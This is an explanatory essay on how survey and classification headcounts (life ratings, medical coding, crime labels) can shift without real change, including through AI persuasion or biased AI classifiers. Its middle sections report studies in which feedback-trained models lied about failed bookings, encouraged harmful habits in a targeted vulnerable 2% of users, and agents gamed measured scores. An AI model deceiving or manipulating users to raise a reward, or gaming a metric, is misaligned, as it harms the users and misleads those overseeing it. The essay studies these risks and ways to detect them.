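The term dates from 1979. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, people who had been through a programme meant to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that it had helped. George Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants now had a different standard for dogmatism. They proposed asking people after a programme to rate how they had been before it, a question known as a then-test. The change in a person's rating then splits into two parts:

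after − before = (after − then) + (then − before)

The first part estimates the real change and the second estimates the change in standards. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain as 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks he should have rated the earlier pain as 6. So his pain fell by 1 point on his new standard, and recalibration accounts for the other 2 points of the drop.

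This assumes that Bill remembers his earlier pain correctly. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* reports that people tend to overrate their past health, which would make a successful treatment look less effective. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method separates a change of standards from a memory error. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) state the objection in their title, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. Asking people to recall the number they gave last time and comparing it with the record has the same problem.

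Anchoring vignettes don't rely on memory. A vignette is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Joan reads in spring about Alan, who is 60, has a steady job and a bad back, and sees his daughter once a month. If she gives him a 5 then and a 6 when she reads the same description in autumn, she is probably using the scale more generously.

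If Joan's memory were perfect, the two methods would give these results:

| Why Joan now says 7 | How she now rates last spring | Her ratings of Alan |
|---|---|---|
| New knee | 6 | 5, then 5 |
| Kinder judgement of her own life | 7 | 5, then 5 |
| New scale | 7 | 5, then 6 |
| Polite answer | 6 or 7 | 5, then 5 |

The kinder judgement looks like the new scale on a then-test and like the new knee on a vignette, but using both tests can, at least on paper, distinguish it from either. The polite answer can still look like a new knee or a kinder judgement. If Joan has become more forgiving of everyone's life, she will also rate Alan higher, which looks like a new scale. Vignettes also assume that people judge strangers by the standards they apply to themselves and that they all picture Alan in roughly the same way.

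Researchers can also look at what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even simple self-reports of happiness correlate with friends' reports, smiling, health and how long people live. If a programme raises people's ratings from 6 to 7 and the change is real, they should resemble people who were at 7 without it in these ways. Joan's friends might notice a new knee or a kinder judgement, but they wouldn't notice if she had only been polite to an interviewer.

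Behaviour is less useful for telling a better life from resignation. Someone who has found a good job and someone who has given up looking for one will both stop applying for jobs. In Andhra Pradesh, the women complained more as their conditions improved.

### Uneven steps and moving cutpoints

The economists Bond and Lang (2019) raise a different objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. They argue that answers on these scales can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and nobody knows how far apart the cutpoints are, which are the points where one answer gives way to the next.

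Suppose 100 people all say they are "pretty happy". A year later, 60 say "very happy" and 40 say "not too happy". If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are worth 1, 2 and 3, the average has risen from 2 to 2.2. If they are worth 0, 5 and 6, because the drop from "pretty happy" to "not too happy" is much bigger than the step up to "very happy", the average has fallen from 5 to 3.6. The answers don't show which set of values is right.

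Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that research based on these answers would be in trouble if many results could be reversed like this. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues in reply that we should ask how close the steps are to equal, since small differences may not matter in practice. The result in the example reverses only if one step is more than one and a half times as big as the other. That is possible, but a critic should give some reason to believe it.

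A headcount avoids this problem. If "very happy" means the same thing in both years, 60 more people really are at that level, however far apart the steps are. Bond and Lang (2015) state in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the slides for an earlier talk, that their objection holds even if everyone turns happiness into answers in the same way, but a headcount depends on that assumption. If people start saying "very happy" at a lower level of happiness, the share rises although nobody is happier, even if the steps are equal.

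## What could an AI do if it could persuade the people surveyed?

Suppose a health insurer gives its million customers an AI assistant to talk to about their lives. Every few weeks, customers answer Gallup's two ladder questions in the app, and the insurer pays the company that runs the assistant according to the share who count as thriving. The company can train the assistant on the answers, or try several versions and keep the one with the highest share of thriving customers. Either way, it ends up with an assistant that does whatever raises the answers.

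Part of this already exists in Ash, a chatbot app for mental health support. For *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), 1,284 new users rated their life satisfaction in the app when they started and again four weeks later. The purpose was to evaluate the app, and nothing in the study suggests that the company trained the chatbot on the ratings, though it would have the data to do so.

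It would be much harder to train an AI on a national survey than on a question inside the app, which links each conversation to an answer. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in a typical country, and nobody could work out which of a million conversations had changed the result.

### Why the gains are near the cutoff

The company's income depends only on how many people cross the cutoff, so it can ignore most of what happens in its users' lives:

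| Ratings before (now, in five years) | Ratings after | Change in the thriving count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 | None |
| 6 and 8 | 7 and 8 | One more |
| 7 and 7 | 7 and 8 | One more |
| 10 and 10 | 7 and 8 | None |

The first person has probably gained the most and the last has lost a lot, but neither affects what the insurer pays.

Training a chatbot to raise the headcount also teaches it little about helping people far below the cutoff of 7. A common way to train a chatbot with rewards is to generate several replies to similar people, compare the rewards, and make the replies with above-average rewards more likely. No single conversation will take someone from 2 to 7, so every reply to that person gets a reward of zero and the chatbot has no difference to learn from. When someone is at 6, some replies lead to a 7 and others don't, so the chatbot learns almost entirely from people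 close to the cutoff.

If the assistant can also start conversations, training will favour starting them with users just below the threshold. A conversation that raises someone's rating of their current life by one step immediately adds them to the headcount if they answered 6 and 8, but not if they answered 5 and 8.

An AI assistant could raise people's ratings without improving their lives, even if nobody intends to deceive them. Joan, the bus driver with the painful knee, rates her life a 6. The assistant could help her get a date for an operation, which might improve her life, but the operation is months away and she will rate her life in the app again tonight. It could instead ask her what went well this week, or mention that most people with a steady job and grown-up sons say 7 or 8, whether or not that is true. If Joan and people like her say 7 more often after those last two approaches,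 training will make the assistant use them more. The reward is the same whether Joan now judges her life more kindly (which some philosophers would count as a gain), uses the scale differently or is only being polite.

### How far can a conversation move an answer?

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

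A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. In both cases the message shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

One method from Hackenburg and colleagues would suit the insurer's contractor well. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points on average to the persuasiveness of two models that anyone can download. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive. The leading commercial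 models gained less than a point. A company with enough ladder answers could build the same system to predict life ratings instead of opinions.

The chatbots were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A shift of 10 points out of 100 would be a whole step on the ladder, but life ratings may be harder to move. Many people have never thought much about some of the 707 issues in the experiments, but they know their own lives better than a chatbot does. A chatbot can also produce far more facts about tax policy than about a stranger's marriage. On the other hand, Gallup unintentionally lowered Americans' life ratings by 0.6 of a step in 2009 by asking a few questions about politics.

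The models in the experiments are also old by now. Among them, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, so current models may do somewhat better.

Persuading people of something and getting them to act on it seem to be different skills. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first study, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who chatted to an AI about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

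The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. But the mismatch also appears in individual strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, raising them by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques.

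Answering a survey question is also an action, and it is easier than signing a petition, so an assistant might get someone to say 7 without changing what they think of their life. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and someone hesitating between 6 and 7 may be in a similar position. This is only an analogy, because the researchers paid people to take part, asked them to do small favours for political causes, and didn't ask anyone to rate their life.

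### What training on approval can teach a model

The insurer's assistant is an extreme case of a common risk. AI companies already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and a model trained on them may learn to produce whatever gets a thumbs-up.

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it towards the conversations these users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

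In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the trained model told them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model now tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

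In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers set up only 2% of these users to reward encouragement, and described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful habits of that 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. Leaving the gullibility out of the descriptions did not change the result. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with this 2% looked no worse than before training.

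When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply, so this doesn't mean the model believed it was helping.

The experiment shows that targeting can come from training alone, since nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose how the simulated users gave rewards, and the models were tiny by today's standards. The 2% were also easy to manipulate, which is different from being close to a cutoff. But borderline users would be easier to find than gullible ones, because the app already has their last answer.

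Real people can also reward the wrong replies. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

Later work has looked at ratings from an assistant's actual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that might "disempower" someone, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

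They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The ratings don't establish that people like being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Most of these conversations also showed only a potential for harm.

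The few cases with signs of actual harm are more informative. When users had acted against their values on the AI's advice, for example by sending a message it drafted, the ratings were well below average, and many of these users said they regretted it. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. If that is right, a thumbs-down gives some protection against harm that people notice, but someone who has been nudged from 6 to 7 probably wouldn't notice.

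Sharma and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training would make the problem worse. They had a preference model, which scores replies during training, rate answers to 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so this training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged them in Claude. The preference model's makers had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, whereas the insurer's reward would count only the number of people above the cutoff.

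### People take the advice, but do they feel better?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested what happens after people discuss their problems with an AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

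Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI also gave suggestions to people who had only talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The researchers combined answers to 90 questions about mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had gone and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

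About 6% to 8% of people in every group, whatever they had talked about, moved from the healthy to the clinical side of a cutoff on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Some people cross a cutoff within a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and a company that tracked only its own users could easily credit or blame the chatbot for the change.

Judging by the trial, one ordinary conversation seems unlikely to raise anyone's wellbeing score for long. But nobody had trained GPT-4o to raise the score, so the trial is weaker evidence about the insurer's assistant. Even a brief effect could change the statistics. If talking about a hobby cheers someone up for an evening and the app asks for their rating that evening, the higher rating is counted. An assistant that people use every day could renew the effect each time.

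Giving the chatbot information about the user helped only a little. When Luettgau and colleagues gave it people's personal details and questionnaire answers, the share who said they had followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who got personalized advice also had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than those who got impersonal advice, but no higher than the hobby group. In the political experiments, personal information added less than half a point to persuasion on average.

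A more recent Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested personalisation by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no information about them. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. The study's main questions were about closeness, reliance and sharing personal information, and did not include wellbeing. It cites a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving the AI access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health.

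All of these studies used personal information to decide what to say. Someone trying to raise a headcount would mainly use it to decide whom to talk to, which none of the studies tested.

### Has anyone tested this on life ratings?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI tries to raise people's answers to a life-evaluation question such as Gallup's. The studies above measured political attitudes, petition signing, approval of a chatbot, advice-taking and a very broad wellbeing score, though a few other studies have come closer to such an experiment.

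In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing, with help from an AI, about what they were grateful for. Before and after, participants answered five questions about their satisfaction with life, scored from 5 to 35 in total. The average rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points, depending on the group, though nobody's job, health or marriage is likely to have changed in the meantime. If life ratings on the ladder moved by the same fraction of the scale, they would rise by 0.3 to 0.7 of a step.

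But the AI may have contributed little to the gain in life satisfaction. Everyone in the study had AI help, and psychologists had linked gratitude exercises to higher wellbeing long before chatbots existed. The AI suggested how some participants might continue their sentences and only asked others questions, but the gain didn't detectably differ between these groups. The researchers hadn't told the AI to raise the scores, and they didn't check whether the gain lasted until the next day.

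Some participants may have guessed that they were supposed to feel better. But they also reported more negative feelings after writing, which is hard to explain if they were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an AI wellbeing app called Flourish on 486 American students over six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than students on a waiting list. Their scores for "flourishing", a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, held steady, while the waiting-list group's scores fell slightly. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The students knew whether they had the app, so some of the benefit could have come from expecting it to work. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish,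 and a third owns shares in it.

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was unpleasant. That may not carry over to the ladder, because passing moods seem to have little effect on life ratings.

Long-term use of AI companions may even lower the wellbeing people report. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But users chose how much to use the app, and people whose lives are getting worse may turn to it more. If the companions do cause the harm, a company that wants high ratings every month for years would have a reason to avoid making its users dependent, while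 a company paid on next month's rating would not.

### A hypothetical estimate

In the absence of a direct test, the size of the effect on a headcount is a guess. The following estimate is hypothetical and rests on five assumptions:

- Half of a country's adults talk to the assistant.
- It raises their life ratings by 0.12 standard deviations on average. This is the combined effect on life satisfaction and wellbeing in seven trials of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, according to *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*.
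- The standard deviation of ladder answers is 2, so the average rise is 0.24 of a step.
- Each tenth of a step adds 1.3 percentage points to the thriving share, as in Gallup's correction of its 2008 figures.
- The effect is still there when the interviewer calls.

Among the assistant's users, the thriving share would rise by 2.4 × 1.3, or about 3.1 percentage points. For the whole country, it would rise by half that, about 1.6 points. In the United States, this would mean roughly 4 million more thriving adults.

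The true figure could easily be very different. The 95% confidence interval for the seven trials runs from 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, which would give a national rise of 0.4 to 2.7 points. When the reviewers left out two influential studies, the interval included zero. Results from teenagers and young adults may not apply to pensioners. Some or all of the effect in the trials could also be a real benefit, in which case the higher headcount would be partly or wholly justified.

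The estimate also assumes that the assistant affects everyone equally. An assistant trained to improve the headcount could get the same result by moving the answers of 16 people in every 1,000 over the cutoff, without changing anyone else's.

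## What could an AI do if it classified the cases?

An AI system that assigns the labels can change a headcount without persuading anybody. American medicine already uses such systems. During an appointment, an AI "scribe" listens to the doctor and patient and drafts the notes, which the doctor is supposed to check. Afterwards someone turns the notes into standard codes for the diagnoses and the treatment, and the codes determine what the insurer pays. Software often suggests codes to a human coder, and some newer tools can assign them alone. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

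Crime reports, benefit claims and waiting lists also need someone to turn a written file into a label, so similar software could do that work. Medical coding is a useful case because a lot of money depends on it and both sides have published figures. The incentive is the reverse of the one in policing, since a hospital earns more when its patients look sicker, while a police commander looks better when fewer crimes count as serious.

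### Why a classifier might lean one way

The simplest reason is an instruction, such as a police chief could give by telling an AI to choose the least serious offence that the facts allow. The closest example in medicine comes from the insurer Cigna, which in October 2025 began automatically lowering many claims for complex appointments by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*. An instruction like this is fairly easy to investigate, because somebody had to write it down.

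A company could also train the classifier on the count, or on money that depends on it. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a coding tool and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue. That version will probably resolve doubtful cases upwards, even if nobody at the company mentioned doing so. Hospitals can have the same effect when they choose between finished products. If they buy whichever tool earns most, tools that resolve doubtful cases upwards will spread, including any whose developers cared only about accuracy.

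In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators repeatedly found AI agents improving a measured score instead of doing the task the score was meant to measure. These findings are a reason to be careful about rewarding a classifier for improving the count, though they don't show that any medical coding tool has behaved this way.

A classifier can also favour one label without being instructed or rewarded to do so. It may have learned from old files in which officers under pressure usually picked the lesser offence, or a phrase in its guidelines may push close cases toward one label. People have biases too, but those of a hundred officers differ and partly cancel out. If one model labels every file, its bias affects the whole count, and a software update can change that bias overnight.

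### Anaemia after childbirth

American insurers mostly pay hospitals a set amount for each stay, depending on its "diagnosis-related group". Many of these groups have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move a patient into a higher tier, which pays more because such patients usually need more care. The share of stays in the higher tiers is therefore a headcount indicator, and a single extra diagnosis code can move a stay across the cutoff.

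Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues examined this share for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026). They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted only the groups that have tiers. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. The hospitals with the largest increase started lower, so part of their rise could be catching up, but they finished 4.4 percentage points above the others.

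Wennberg and colleagues' main example is anaemia caused by blood loss, which in maternity wards usually follows heavy bleeding after a birth. They separated the hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% from the others, and compared the diagnosis with blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
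| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 maternity admissions, the fast-growing hospitals recorded 83 more cases of anaemia and gave 4 more women a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rate flat, which is a little too strong, since it rose by half from a very low level. But at the start there was one transfusion for every five diagnoses, so if the hospitals had simply seen more women who were just as ill, about 2.5% of admissions would have involved a transfusion by the end.

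In 2022 these hospitals recorded anaemia half as often as the others, which suggests that they were missing cases. Better records could have brought their rate up to about 8%, but it rose to 12.3%. Either they now record mild cases that other hospitals still miss, or they are giving the diagnosis to women who don't have it.

One insurer audited patients' charts at a single hospital system, which was among the biggest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions diagnosed with anaemia after childbirth rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the condition. If those cases were typical, the true share in 2024 was below 4.7%, not far from the 2022 figure.

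This is the study's strongest evidence of wrong labels, because somebody compared the label with the patient's record. But it comes from one system, which the insurer picked because its figures looked extreme, so it is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals. The insurer also used its own obstetrician for the audit and would save money if the diagnoses were wrong.

### Was it the AI?

Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their coding changed, and did not measure which of them used AI. They write only that the timing and pattern of the increases "coincide with" the spread of AI tools. As examples, they list press releases, mostly from companies that sell such tools, that name the hospital systems these companies work with. The trade publication DHInsights noted that the study doesn't identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. BCBSA went further in its press release,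 saying the study "suggests" that the growing use of AI in hospital billing is driving up costs.

Hospitals were also coding patients as sicker long before generative AI. Wennberg and colleagues note that government inspectors found Medicare coding moved steadily towards more severe categories between 2014 and 2019. Human coders did most of that work by hand. AI could have sped up this practice, or some hospitals could have done more of it under new managers without changing their software.

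BCBSA followed up in September with a study of 2024 and 2025. It estimated that billing for more intensive care had cost the association's insurers an extra $942 million compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage of the intestines rose by 55% and of excess acid in the body by 33%. Patients with a diagnosis of anaemia again did not get more transfusions. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, concluded that AI was finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients". The gap between diagnosis and treatment gives some support to his claim that patients weren't sicker, but it can't show whether software or a person added the diagnoses.

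*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a paper by the health data company Trilliant Health, looks at how six large health systems billed for outpatient appointments from 2018 to 2024. Trilliant chose systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. These appointments have up to five levels of complexity, and Trilliant counted the top two as high intensity. For new patients, the high-intensity share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the system, and reached 80% at one. For existing patients, it rose by 7 to 12 points.

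The study has no comparison group of systems without AI scribes, so it can't isolate their effect either. Scribes began to spread quickly only near the end of the period. A rule change in 2021 also made the level depend mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the appointment took, and less on how fully the doctor had written up the history and examination. Trilliant's earlier research had found higher levels spreading through doctors' offices, urgent care centres and emergency departments across the country. Trilliant accepts that the causes "are not clearly understood".

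A study at the University of California, San Francisco did have a comparison group. From January 2023 to April 2025, researchers followed 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom started using an AI scribe. The scribe users billed 5.8% more "relative value units", the standard measure of how much work a service involves, and saw 2.8% more patients a week. If each extra appointment had brought in the usual number of units, the extra appointments would explain about half of the increase in billing. The rest, about 3% per appointment, came from doing more for each patient or from coding the same work at a higher level, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Doctors also chose whether to use the scribe, so those who volunteered early may have already differed from the others.

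AI scribes therefore probably raise billing somewhat, at least among keen users at one institution. But 3% per appointment is small compared with a tripling of anaemia diagnoses. If AI contributed much to that tripling, it was probably through software that searches the whole record for billable conditions, which the San Francisco study did not test. The University of Minnesota's School of Public Health has announced a nationwide study of scribes and coding.

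### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals argue that the new codes describe real conditions. Hurried doctors leave things out of their notes, such as a long-standing illness that didn't come up that day, and an AI scribe that records the whole conversation will catch more of them. Dai and colleagues, independent academics worried about an "arms race" over coding, agree that under-documentation is common and that additional codes often reflect details doctors used to omit. A randomised trial also found that billing diagnoses became more accurate when AI wrote the notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

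Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), which represents hospital finance staff, objected to using transfusions as the test. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), he said doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, and that the absence of a transfusion "does not invalidate the diagnosis". He is right, and this weakens the comparison in the table, but it doesn't rebut the audit, which checked clinical criteria rather than treatment.

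The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a different explanation, that patients really are sicker. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases now get treated outside hospital, which leaves the harder ones in the wards. These are good reasons to expect a slow national rise, but they can't explain why anaemia after childbirth tripled at some maternity wards in three years while hardly changing at the others.

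Both sides of the argument about accuracy can be right. Suppose a woman has mild anaemia after giving birth and needs only iron tablets. In 2022 nobody would have recorded it, but in 2025 the software finds the blood test and adds the code. The code is correct, but she is no sicker than she would have been in 2022, and the insurer may pay the hospital as if her stay had been complicated. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's summary of its workshop for hospitals, insurers and technology companies, makes the more general point that more intensive coding would raise costs even if every code were accurate. Codes like hers also raise the count of complicated births in the statistics without any change in the births themselves.

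### Who gains from which answer

Hospitals have a clear interest in believing that the codes are right. Estimates of how much they gain vary widely. The San Francisco researchers put the extra revenue at about $3,044 a year for each doctor, whereas *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained $1,004 a month for each provider, or about $12,000 a year. Companies that sell the software use such figures to advertise it. Wennberg and colleagues quote one company that promises hospitals five dollars back for every dollar they spend. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), the billing companies blame the billing system itself.

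Insurers gain if people believe the codes are inflated, since that justifies paying less. The American Hospital Association complains that some insurers cut payments automatically without looking at the medical records, and often back down when a hospital appeals. It also accuses insurers of inflating codes themselves. Private insurers that run Medicare plans get more public money for sicker members, and the association cites an official 2025 estimate that upcoding, or recording people as sicker than the facts support, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them.

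Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March 2026 that it is hard to know whether the increases reflect more complex care or higher spending on the same care. She guessed that the truth was "probably somewhere in between", HFMA reported.

Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take some kind of conspiracy between software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems. But counts at those systems could shift in the same direction without conspiracy or dishonesty. If several companies each built a tool that catches every condition a patient might have but is less careful about ruling conditions out, their customers' counts would all rise.

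### Can anyone check?

In principle, an AI scribe should make codes easier to check. Trilliant points out that it creates a digital record of every appointment, so an insurer that suspects a code could compare it with what the doctor and patient said. That would be much better than relying only on a note the doctor typed from memory.

GAO's July 2026 review is less encouraging. It found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are, and noted that some may not keep the recording or the transcript. In that case, the AI's summary is the only surviving record of the conversation, so a reviewer who checks a code against it can't tell whether the summary itself is accurate. One developer reported more than 95% accuracy at a group of five hospitals. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose 5% of a hospital's 100,000 codes are wrong. If half the errors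 make patients look sicker and half make them look healthier, they cancel out in the total. If all of them make patients look sicker, accuracy is still 95% but the total is 5,000 too high.

GAO concluded that the overall effect on health spending is uncertain, and that policymakers need more information about how well the tools perform to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

### When someone answers "six or seven"

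Survey companies have begun to try AI interviewers, which have to fit spoken replies into fixed categories. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested one on a panel of 104 American adults in March and April 2025. When it asked people about their politics, the choices included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". Some people just said "liberal". In the March survey, the AI would then record "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant.

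Leybzon and colleagues noticed this and changed the system before the April survey so that it asked a follow-up question when more than one answer might fit. They describe the problem as occasional, and the pilot was too small to show whether it would have changed any published percentage. They also warn that people who are asked to clarify their answers too often may get annoyed and hang up.

On Gallup's ladder, the equivalent reply is "six or seven". Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people in a survey say this about their lives today and expect at least an 8 in five years. They count as thriving if the interviewer records a 7 and as struggling if the interviewer records a 6. If human interviewers split them evenly, 20 of the 40 count as thriving. From the same replies, an AI that always records the higher number would count all 40 as thriving and raise the national figure by 2 percentage points,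 while one that always records the lower number would count none and reduce it by 2 points.

Neither habit is dishonest, and a consistent rule might even be better than fifty interviewers each deciding according to mood. If the AI had conducted the survey from the start, the level would be slightly off but the trend would be sound. Comparing two surveys becomes misleading if the polling company replaced its human interviewers with an AI, or updated the AI, between them. Asking respondents "which is closer, six or seven?" avoids most of this problem.

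### Ten thousand doubtful files

The effect can be much larger when officials have to classify whole files. A hypothetical police force records 25,000 clearly serious crimes a year and has another 10,000 doubtful files, in which the facts fit either a serious offence or a lesser one, like the Washington shooting that could have been an assault or endangerment. Officers give half of the doubtful files the lesser label. The force then hands the doubtful files to an AI, which gives 60% of them the lesser label.

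| | Officers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly serious | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Doubtful, serious label | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Doubtful, lesser label | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Serious crimes reported | 30,000 | 29,000 |

Recorded serious crime falls by 1,000 cases, or 3.3%, although the same things happened to the same people. A supervisor who opens any one of the 6,000 files will find a label that the facts support and probably a well-written explanation of it. Investigators in Washington had emails, witnesses and a captain who confessed, but in this case there may be no order to find and nobody with anything to confess.

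The AI might also be right. Perhaps the officers had been too severe for years, and a panel of judges would have given 60% of these files the lesser label. The new figure would then be better, but the drop from 30,000 to 29,000 still wouldn't reflect a fall in crime.

A single change of this kind lowers the count once, but software is updated regularly. If each year's version gave the lesser label to another 2% of the doubtful files, recorded serious crime would fall by a further 200 cases every year. That could happen by chance for a year or two, but it becomes much more likely if the force tries several versions each year and the people who choose between them are also held accountable for the crime figures.

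## How can such movement be detected and prevented?

If an AI gives a doubtful crime report the lesser label, nobody can tell from that one report whether the AI is biased. Thousands of cases together can show more, especially when each has a score. If someone has been moving borderline cases across a cutoff, there will be too few cases just on one side of it and too many just on the other. Economists call this pile-up bunching.

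### Counting the cases beside the cutoff

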